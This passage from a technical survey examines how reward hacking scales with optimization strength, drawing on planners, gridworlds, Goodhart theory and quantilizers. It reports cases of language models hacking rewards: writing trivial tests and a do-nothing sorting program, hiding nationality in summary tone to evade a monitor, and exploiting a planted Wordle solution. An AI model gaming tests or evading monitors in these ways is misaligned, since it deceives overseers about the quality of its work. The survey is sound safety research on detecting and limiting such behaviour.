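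UCT judges a move by averaging the results of the positions it has visited below that move, but those averages become uninformative deep in the tree. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the opponent is winning in 50% of the possible positions two turns after a good first move, compared with 75% after a bad one. After four turns, the figures are 62.5% and 68.8%, and after six they are 65.6% and 67.2%, with both approaching two-thirds. If UCT spreads its search evenly, more search mostly adds deep positions that look the same for both moves, and these outweigh the few shallow ones that differ.

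Nguyen and Ramanujan saw the same decline when they gave UCT the true value of every position, as long as UCT explored widely enough. UCT eventually finds the best move, but this can take far more search than is practical. About 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, so unforgiving positions are common in at least one real game. They didn't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, where such positions are mixed with forgiving ones.

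In these games the reward is winning, so the proxy and the true reward are the same and fall together. An experimenter who sees true reward fall as the search budget grows could easily mistake the decline for reward hacking.

### When wider search helps

In other settings, a larger budget helps a lot even though both the model and the score are imperfect. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies planners given a picture of the desired outcome. A learned model predicts where each sequence of actions will lead, and the planner scores the sequence by how close the prediction is to the goal picture in the model's internal representation. The planner samples many sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new ones around them and repeats.

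On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target, Zhang and Li compared search budgets of 5 rounds of 64 samples and 30 rounds of 300, keeping plan length the same. When the agent followed one plan per episode to the end without revising it, it succeeded in 18 of 144 episodes (12.5%) with the small budget and 97 (67.4%) with the large one. Success also rose on the two other tasks they tested this way, and for both models they used.

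The extra search helped by improving the whole set of candidates. After the small search on Push-T, the top-scoring sequence in the last round succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random sequence from that round. After the large search, both succeeded 66.7% of the time, so the final choice among candidates added almost nothing. The score could guide the search to a promising region but couldn't identify the best plan within it.

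Zhang and Li also separated errors in the model from errors in the score. They carried out each candidate sequence and applied the same score to the real outcome instead of the predicted one. They rated the choices on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. For one of the models, using real outcomes improved the result on a maze task from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from bad predictions. On Push-T, the result improved only from 0.58 to 0.53, so most of the error came from the score.

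The study tested only two search budgets, so it can't show whether success would eventually fall with more search. Optimizing a flawed score can still improve results a lot if the score roughly tracks the true goal, as most of the proxies in Karwowski and colleagues' worlds did. But a much wider search would reach more extreme candidates, some of which could exploit the score's flaws.

### Which errors grow with depth

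Whether model errors hurt a deeper planner depends on what the model gets wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests this in an eight-by-eight gridworld where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the state's twelve variables matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six are distractions, such as a colour or a randomly moving object.

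Across 55 models, the planner's success rate correlated only weakly with total prediction error (rank correlation −0.25) but strongly with error on the variables that matter (−0.84). Two models differed by only 1% in total error, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the first, whose errors were all on the distractions, and 37% of the time with the second.

Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner ignores the distractions when it evaluates a predicted state. A planner that had to learn which variables matter could be misled by the distractions. The more useful finding is that errors on the relevant variables get worse with depth because they accumulate over the simulated steps. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, which removes any error smaller than half a cell, but the accumulated error eventually exceeds that limit.

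Suppose each simulated step adds independent, normally distributed noise to a coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cells. After one step, the error exceeds half a cell about 1% of the time. After four steps, the standard deviation doubles to 0.4 cells, and the error exceeds half a cell about 21% of the time. The noise would rarely affect a planner of depth 1, but a planner of depth 4 would often evaluate the wrong cell. Wang and colleagues found that deeper planning amplified errors on the relevant variables. Depth should do little harm when the model's errors are limited to variables that don't affect the decision.

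### Limiting the horizon on purpose

If exploits tend to need more foresight than honest work, short-sighted agents should hack less. Karwowski and colleagues found some evidence for this in 1,000 random decision problems with discount factors (γ) between 0 and 1. As γ rose, true reward fell further from its peak, but the effect was tiny. In a straight-line fit, the average normalized drop rose from about 0.003 at γ = 0 to about 0.010 at γ = 1, and the correlation was 0.07.

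The experiment is also a weak test of short-sighted agents, because it uses the same discount factor for the agent's planning and for totaling the true reward. Lowering that factor shortens the agent's horizon, but it also makes later true reward count for less in the evaluation. Isolating the effect of the agent's horizon would require separate discount factors for planning and evaluation, which Jiang and colleagues used.

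Farquhar and colleagues varied only the agent's horizon. In their gridworld, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a point for each box, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can exploit this by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The true reward gives a point for the first box and subtracts one for the second. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and they tested every horizon from 1 to 50.

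An agent with a very short horizon can't plan as far as the hole from most starting positions, so it needs another source of guidance. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), adds an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. The agent optimizes only its near-term reward plus this score. In MONA's basic form, the horizon is one step.

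With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera from more starting positions. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, so only a middle range of horizons produced the intended behaviour. With very noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed, but some horizon still gave good results without reward hacking.

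The width of the safe range again depended on the exploit. In one variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before reward hacking appeared. Farquhar and colleagues note that in a real task, the designer wouldn't know how complex the exploit is and would have to guess conservatively. The approval score was also unusually good, because the researchers computed it from a policy optimal for the true reward and then added noise.

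They also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with the reward from the second, taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with a one-step horizon wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less proxy reward but did better on hidden tests, although both models had received the same rewards at each step.

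The approval has to come from a prediction rather than from what happens. In another task, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions a frozen copy of a model made from each summary. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the reward hacking returned even with a one-step horizon.

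### What a short horizon costs

A short horizon also rules out honest plans that take many steps. Suppose the two-goal robot has a third, honest route that earns 20 points on both rewards after eight steps. The exhaustive planner now earns a true reward of 5 at depths 2 to 5, 0 at depths 6 and 7, and 20 from depth 8 onwards. A designer who limits the planner to depth 5 avoids the exploit but gives up 15 points of true reward.

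In the same world, the discounting planner never takes the exploit, because one of the honest options is always worth more. It switches directly from the 5-point goal to the 20-point goal when γ passes about 0.794. A designer who saw only the depth sweep would therefore conclude that long-term planning was dangerous here, even though the discount sweep alone would show no danger.

Approval can restore some of the lost foresight, but only as much as the overseer has. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with perfect approval would be optimal, and that one whose approval reflects an expert's policy does at least as well as the expert. They concede that their method would be unlikely to discover anything like Move 37, a move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who mistakes a very good plan for a bad one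 won't approve its first step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose the method for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

Limiting the planning horizon can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could ignore the problem in its second step and write a program that just returns the expected answer to each test. A chatbot that flatters its user gets its reward in one reply. The designer also decides what counts as one step. If the two-goal robot had a fifth action that ran the whole six-step exploit, a planner of depth 1 would find the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which becomes harder as agents learn to do more in one step.

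## Deciding whether reward hacking has a threshold

The planner that switched to its exploit at depth six lost all its true reward in one step, while a random planner in the same world lost it gradually. People say in both cases that reward hacking begins past some threshold, but by "threshold" they may mean any of three things. The first appearance of an exploit is the lowest optimization strength at which any run uses it. The turning point is the strength at which expected true reward peaks. A behavioural jump is an abrupt switch between kinds of behaviour when strength rises slightly.

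### One sweep, three thresholds

Suppose a warehouse robot starts each run from one of 20 positions. Delivering a parcel earns one point on both the proxy and the true reward. Holding the parcel under a faulty scanner earns two points on the proxy and nothing on the true reward. If the scanner is within the robot's planning depth, the robot uses it. If only the delivery point is within that depth, the robot delivers the parcel. Otherwise, it waits.

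| Planning depth | Positions from which it delivers | Uses the scanner | Waits | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The exploit first appears at depth 3, true reward peaks at depth 4, and the big jump comes at depth 7, because 14 of the positions are in a side room seven steps from the scanner. A designer who keeps the depth below 3 gets a true reward of 0.50, while one who stops at depth 4 gets 0.80 and one who stops at depth 6 gets 0.70.

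First appearance is the least stable of the three because it depends on how many runs the experimenter watches. An exploit that occurs in 1% of runs has a 10% chance of showing up in ten runs and a 95% chance in 300. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) therefore reports it as a distribution. Language models played ten consecutive games of Wordle, with a memory of earlier games and a planted way to access the solution. They often needed several games to discover the exploit. Once a model had used it, it did so again at a much higher rate, though part of that difference could be because some runs are more prone to cheating throughout.

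The same variation appears in training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models that learn to code by reinforcement learning. The step at which detectable hacking began varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs, and the initial hacking rate did not determine it. *SimHack* therefore predicts a distribution of starting steps instead of a single one. Its simulator, which learns from a few smaller runs, predicted the median starting step for new recipes with a relative error of 11.3%.

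An exploit can also appear, recede and return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes training runs in which models went back to hacking after a phase of honest problem solving. When the problems were easier, one of the two models never went back. The experimenters also limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update, and lowering this limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking sooner. Whether and when hacking returned therefore depended on how much reward honest work could earn, as well as on the amount of training.

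### Abrupt shifts in four simulators

The best-known evidence for behavioural jumps comes from a 2022 study in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed proxies in four simulators. The simulators covered self-driving cars sharing a road with human drivers, a government setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, a controller giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and an agent playing Riverraid. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to something the designer cared about. Others measured a different quantity, or measured the right one in too small an area.

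| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health costs too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
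| Insulin | Scores health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |

In the clearest case, a self-driving car has to merge from an on-ramp into human-driven traffic. The designer wants short commutes, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged, but agents with larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there.

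Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the motorway and a 21st car slows them all to 23 metres per second by merging, which it does at the same speed. If it stops instead, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and the average speed is 500/21, or 23.8, so the proxy reward is higher. But the average commute is longer. Over a one-kilometre trip, every car takes about 43 seconds if the 21st car merges. If it stops and takes ten minutes while the others take 40 seconds, the average is 67 seconds.

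A partial version of this exploit may not raise the proxy reward at all. A car that creeps down the ramp and merges late still slows the others, and its own low speed lowers the average too. If so, an agent has little reason to shift gradually from merging to stopping, and switches only once it can find the whole manoeuvre. Pan and colleagues pointed out that such shifts are hard to monitor for, because the behaviour of weaker agents doesn't predict them.

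This is good evidence that jumps can happen, but limited evidence for a threshold in optimization strength. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, the training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations, all of which change what an agent can do. The car example may show how much skill an agent needs to find the exploit, which may differ from how much optimization pressure it takes to make the agent prefer it.

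They identified a shift when the kind of behaviour changed and true reward fell sharply, without using a statistical test for a break. Their classification records whether each proxy produced a shift, but not how much results varied among independently trained agents of the same size. The evidence that true reward fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell abruptly.

### When true reward can turn only once

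For methods that select among finished outputs, there is a mathematical argument that a turning point, if one exists, is unique. Khalaf and colleagues call it the "hacking threshold". Their argument describes each output by its proxy percentile u, from 0 to 1, and writes r(u) for the average true reward of outputs at that percentile. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is

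f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Their theorem makes two assumptions about the selection method. First, when its strength increases, the ratio of the new density to the old one must increase with u, so that higher percentiles are favoured over lower ones. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with strength must also increase with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions. Under these assumptions, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, f is either monotonic or has exactly one peak or trough.

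That last step is too broad. Suppose true reward is 0 for the bottom half of outputs, 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0 between the 90th and 99.9th, and 1 above that. The outputs between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles are exploits, and the top 0.1% are excellent solutions that score even higher. Then f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000 and 0.95 at n = 3,000. The proof fails in such cases because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

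The theorem does hold for best-of-n if r(u) changes direction at most once. Where r is smooth, integrating by parts gives the slope of the curve as

f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r′(u) (−ln u) uⁿ du.

The factor multiplying r′(u) is positive, so f′(n) is a weighted sum of the slopes of r. As n grows, the weight moves to higher percentiles. If r rises up to some percentile and falls above it, f′(n) can switch from positive to negative only once. More generally, the best-of-n curve can't change direction more often than r does. The weight is greatest at u = e^(−1/n), which is about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. An experimenter deciding whether to go beyond 100 samples therefore mainly needs to know how true reward changes around the top 1% of outputs.

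Khalaf and colleagues use the same idea to tune n. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, and solves for the n at which f′(n) = 0. For methods with a temperature, it solves for the temperature instead. In the example above, f′(n) = 0 has two solutions, near 3 and near 45, and the second is the worst setting rather than the best, so r(u) is worth plotting before using the method.

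In one test, they drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With the reversal confined to the top 5%, choosing the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. They also trained small proxy models on the judgements of a larger reward model. In runs that had a peak, an ordinary search over settings found it. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no optimization.

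HedgeTune needs true rewards for calibration, which are already available in a simulation. *Whether or Where?* (2026) takes a related approach, using labelled outcomes to estimate true utility at each proxy rank and then using those estimates to decide when to limit the number of samples. Because the method uses ranks, replacing the proxy with its logarithm or cube would make no difference.

### A railway junction where the start decides

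The general argument for a threshold fails when the exploit is common at the start, as it was under Wahi's proxy B. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The humans prefer both trains to go straight, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values, which act as the proxy, are correct except that they rate the crash highest.

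| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The paper defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a strength k, a target and a starting distribution, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls. As k grows without limit, the probability of getting close to the target's highest possible value approaches 1, and the expected value approaches that maximum. (For bounded targets, these last two requirements are equivalent.)

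The Boltzmann form from earlier satisfies this definition, but so does a rule that jumps to the best-scoring outcome as soon as k is above zero. With the second rule, the trains crash at every positive strength, wherever the agent starts. The definition therefore determines the end of a sweep but not the shape of the curve leading to it.

The following figures come from applying the Boltzmann formula to the railway table, and Cross and colleagues do not report them. If all four outcomes start at 25%, expected true reward falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.38 at k = 5 and 0.26 at k = 10, so there is no safe range. If the crash instead starts at 1% and the other outcomes at 33% each, expected true reward rises at first.

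| k | Chance of a crash | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.79 |
| 9 | 6% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 35 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 60 | 92% | 0.07 |

True reward peaks near k = 9 and falls below its starting value of 0.66 at about k = 25. A crash is already possible at k = 0 and becomes the most likely outcome at about k = 35. So here too an experimenter could name several thresholds.

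The difference between the two starts comes from the covariance between true and proxy reward. Under the Boltzmann form, the slope of expected true reward at any k equals this covariance in the distribution at that k. A little more optimization therefore helps if outcomes with higher proxy reward tend to have higher true reward. In this table, with the remaining probability split equally among the other outcomes, the covariance at the start is positive only if the crash has a probability below 19%.

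| Starting chance of a crash | k at the peak | Expected true reward at the peak | k at which a crash becomes most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0.50 | Any above 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.62 | 11 |
| 1% | 9 | 0.82 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.88 | 58 |

The two reward functions are the same in every row, so a threshold depends on the starting distribution and the optimizer as well as the proxy. It makes no sense to ask at what strength a proxy becomes unsafe without specifying both.

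Cross and colleagues also prove that errors of this kind are hard to exclude. They call a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer, from every starting point that gives each outcome a nonzero probability, drives expected true reward to its lowest possible value. Suppose true reward can range from 0 to 1, not all outcomes are equally good and no outcome is perfect. Then a catastrophic proxy can exist if the designer allows the proxy to be wrong about even one outcome. This result describes the worst proxy that could pass the designer's test as optimization strength grows without limit. It doesn't establish how common such proxies are, and in the sweep by Karwowski and colleagues, true reward fell in only 19.3% of runs.

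### How often the proxy makes very large errors

Another line of theory covers the strongest optimization in a sweep when the proxy equals the true reward plus an error. The outcome depends largely on the error's tail, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, but are less rare under a power law, which has a heavy tail.

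Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and an output needs a proxy reward of at least 11 to be selected. An output with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 11, while one with a true reward of 1 needs an error of at least 10. If the errors are standard normal, exceeding 10 is about 40,000 times as likely as exceeding 11, so selection strongly favours the better output. Now suppose that the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³ and the required proxy reward is 101. Exceeding 100 is only 3% more likely than exceeding 101, so the true reward barely affects which output is selected.

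*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the same contrast in terms of how an output reaches a very high score. When true reward and error are normally distributed, a very high score most likely combines fairly high values of both. When they are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an extreme value of just one. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme value is nearly always the error, and strong selection gives no more true reward than picking at random.

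Kwa and colleagues proved versions of both results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) often uses a bounded true reward, which gives further shapes. The table lists the assumptions behind each result.

| True reward | Error | Independent of each other | Expected true reward as selection gets stronger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite average, no upper limit | Tail lighter than any exponential | Yes | Eventually grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
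| Finite average, tail lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor | Heavy-tailed (subexponential) | Yes | Ends at the base average | Kwa and colleagues |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Yes | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law with finite variance | Yes | Rises, then falls back to the base average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| At most 0, with exponentially rarer bad outcomes | Power law, heaviest for the worst outcomes | No | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

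The exponential case is the boundary between the first two. Its tail shrinks by the same factor for each extra point of error, so raising the cutoff further doesn't change how much more likely one output is to pass than another. If the error averages 0.25, for example, expected true reward levels off at about 0.77.

As long as the error is independent of the true reward, selecting outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold never does worse on average than choosing at random. Both Kwa and colleagues and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warn that real errors are probably not independent. Ambitious plans, for instance, may have a wider range of both real effects and evaluation errors. In the last row of the table, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, so an evaluator who checked the proxy's average accuracy at each level would find nothing wrong.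 But the error has the heaviest tails for the worst outcomes, so those outcomes supply most of the extreme scores.

True reward can fall faster when the error has a lighter tail. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, large errors occur mainly where the true reward is small, and strong selection drives true reward from an average of 1 to its minimum of 0. The error follows a power law with exponent b, where a larger b means a lighter tail, and expected true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹ as the bar m rises. Doubling the bar divides expected true reward by four when b = 3 and by sixteen when b = 5.

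Even a light tail gives no protection if the error depends strongly enough on the true reward. When the two are jointly normal, the same paper shows that each extra point of proxy reward eventually brings

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true reward, where a is the variance of the true reward, b here is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which makes this positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy costs a quarter of a point of true reward. The railway junction has the same problem, with no extreme scores at all.

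Most of these results concern a limit that no simulation reaches. In a small gridworld every reward is bounded, so no error is strictly heavy-tailed, and the sweep ends at whatever behaviour scores highest. Tails still help predict the middle of the curve, and they give another reason not to expect a single peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a rise, a fall and a second rise to a higher level in numerical calculations for one independent, log-normal error, but they caution that the calculation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors.

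### Telling a real jump from an artefact

A coarse grid of settings can make a gradual decline look like a sudden one. Suppose an experimenter runs the railway junction, with the crash starting at 1%, at k = 1, 10 and 100. Expected true reward is 0.70, 0.81 and 0.00, which looks like a collapse. But at k = 20, 30, 40 and 60, it is 0.73, 0.56, 0.34 and 0.07. The experimenter should add settings around any apparent jump and check whether it remains as large when neighbouring settings are closer together.

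The scale of the axis also affects how sudden a change looks. In the same example, the chance of a crash rises from 10% to 90% between about k = 14 and k = 57. On a linear axis from 0 to 60, this rise looks like a long slope. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 1,000, it takes up about a tenth of the width and looks almost vertical. A true discontinuity is vertical on both axes, so it's worth plotting the results on both.

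Some settings, such as the number of candidates drawn, take only whole-number values. Best-of-Poisson, a method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, gets around this by drawing one candidate plus a random number of others, and the average of that random number can take any value. Planning depth is harder to subdivide. One option is to split every move into two half-moves and check whether the switch still happens within a single step.

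A pass-or-fail measure can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake spoils it. If the success rate per step falls from 99% to 90%, the success rate for the whole task falls from 82% to 12%. A sweep should also report a measure that changes gradually, such as the number of correct steps.

Repeated runs matter most when each agent is trained separately. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of different sizes to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. They then tested the models on longer sums than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't. As size grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. A plot of one run per size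 could show a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

The same could happen with reward hacking. Suppose that agents of five sizes hack with probability 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that an agent earns a true reward of 0 if it hacks and 1 if it doesn't. Average true reward falls in a straight line from each size to the next. Yet an experimenter who trains one agent per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single switch from honest work to hacking, at a size that depends on luck. This is the main reason for caution about the abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues reported.

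Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters when they scored each sum by the model's largest error on any digit, a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring alone does not explain them. They also retrained 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions, after randomizing the final layer of each copy separately. When these questions made up a tenth of the training data, the copies split into two groups. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far data depart from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, gave a probability below 0.001 that a single group would produce a split this clear.

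Their results also contain a real threshold. No single-layer model ever learned the general method for addition, and the successful cluster appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. An experimenter looking for the equivalent in reward hacking should separately record the share of runs that use the exploit and the true reward of the other runs, because a change in either can lower the average true reward.

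Averages can hide jumps, too. The warehouse robot's average true reward declines gradually between depths 4 and 6, although from any given position the robot switches abruptly from delivering to using the scanner. The experimenter should plot individual runs next to the average, and include enough runs to show rare outcomes. If 30% of agents hack at some size, a sample of five seeds will include no hacking agents 17% of the time, and a sample of 20 almost never will.

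A change-point test can then compare a smooth curve with a curve that has one break, but searching for the best break will find one even in smooth data. Testing 20 locations, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, produces at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The usual remedy is to fit the smooth curve, generate many artificial sweeps from it with realistic noise, and search each for its best break. The break in the real data counts only if it is larger than nearly all of the artificial ones. The experimenter should choose the measure, the range of settings and the form of the smooth curve before seeing any results, and then repeat the runs near the break with new seeds.

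Altering the exploit is the most direct test of what caused the change. If the warehouse scanner moves two steps further from the side room, the jump should move from depth 7 to depth 9. If a crash at the junction starts out ten times rarer, the peak should move from k = 9 to about 16.5. If the proxy gives a crash 0 instead of 1, true reward should rise steadily towards 0.9. If a decline stays where it was after the experimenter removes the exploit, it must have another cause, such as a second flaw in the proxy, errors in the agent's model or a search method that gets worse the longer it runs.

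## Testing agents that optimize only mildly

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the intuition that reward hacking takes more optimization pressure to discover than the desired behaviour does. If so, a mild optimizer, which stops short of maximizing its reward, can optimize hard enough to find the desired behaviour and stop before it finds the exploit. Early stopping, short planning horizons and tuning n in best-of-n sampling to the peak of true reward all rely on this premise.

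The same paper notes that the benefits of short-horizon training are hard to document because it helps most where overseers wouldn't notice a problem. In a simulation, the experimenter can document these benefits because the true reward is visible.

### Testing the premise in one world

At each optimization strength, the experimenter records how often the agent does what the designer wanted and how often it uses the exploit, then compares the strengths at which the two become common. Of the 4,096 six-step plans available to the two-goal robot, 256 reach the 5-point goal and one reaches the exploit, which scores 9 on the proxy alone. When the robot samples plans at random, it needs 11 draws to reach the goal half the time and about 2,840 to take the exploit half the time, so the premise holds here by a wide margin.

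It fails for Osei's cleaning robot, whose exploit took fewer actions than honest cleaning, and for Wahi's proxy B, whose exploit was common from the start. The test result therefore applies only to one combination of world, proxy and base distribution. An exploit can also do serious damage long before it becomes common, so the experimenter should check where true reward peaks.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

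A satisficer accepts any option whose proxy reward reaches a fixed bar. If the two-goal robot has a bar of 5, 257 plans pass, and one of them is the exploit. The rule doesn't determine which of the 257 the robot follows. If it picks at random, it takes the exploit 0.4% of the time. If its search produces the highest-scoring plans first, it takes the exploit every time and is still a satisficer. With a bar of 6, the exploit is the only plan that passes.

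A quantilizer avoids both problems. It sets its threshold by rank, so that a fraction q of the base distribution passes, and it chooses among the passing options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer that used ordinary traders' behaviour as its base distribution would pick at random from the more profitable things traders do, very few of which cause a crash.

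Here is a sweep over q for the two-goal robot, with random six-step plans as the base.

| q | Reaches the goal | Takes the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 0.02% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 0.2% | 3.13 |
| 0.063 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 4.98 |
| 0.01 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| 0.001 | 75.6% | 24.4% | 3.78 |
| 1/4,096 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

True reward is highest when q is just large enough to include the 257 plans that score anything. As q falls further, the proxy reward keeps rising, from 5.02 at q = 0.063 to 5.98 at q = 0.001, so a designer who saw only the proxy would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same danger, in which adjusting a setting seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

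### The bound on hidden cost

Taylor proved a guarantee that holds even if the designer has no idea what the exploit is. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Since the quantilizer only discards the lower-ranked part of the base and rescales the rest,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of a, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose this is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

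Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base. If the base has an expected hidden cost of 0.02, this bound is 0.2 at q = 0.1 and 2 at q = 0.01. The quantilizer reaches the bound in both cases if the top-ranked action has a base probability of 0.01 and a hidden cost of 2, and every other action has none. It then takes that action 10% of the time at q = 0.1 and always at q = 0.01.

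We can use the bound to weigh gain against risk. In the next table, proxy rewards under the base are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the base's expected hidden cost is again 0.02.

| q | Average proxy reward | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
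| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20.00 | −16.63 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the worst-case loss by ten and adds less proxy reward than the cut before. The guaranteed minimum true reward is highest at about q = 0.05. The actual true reward could be much higher than the guaranteed minimum.

The same bound holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. More generally, suppose an agent draws N actions from the base and picks at random from the k with the highest proxy reward. On average, N × D(a) of the draws are action a, and the agent picks each of them with probability at most 1/k. The chance of picking a is therefore at most (N/k) × D(a). With k = 1, this is best-of-n, and a larger k gives a practical version of a quantilizer with q = k/N.

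With the same worst case, the quantilizer scores higher on the proxy than best-of-n, averaging 1.75 at q = 0.1 in the example above, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. Carey restates Taylor's proof that no other method can score higher on the proxy while keeping the probability of every action to at most 1/q times its base probability.

A limit on KL doesn't cap the probability of rare actions the way a quantilizer does. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely but uses only about 0.08 nats of KL, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.92. If the action has a hidden harm of 1,000, the expected harm rises from 0.001 to 10. Wahi makes the general point that a constraint on optimization guarantees a limit only on the quantity it controls.

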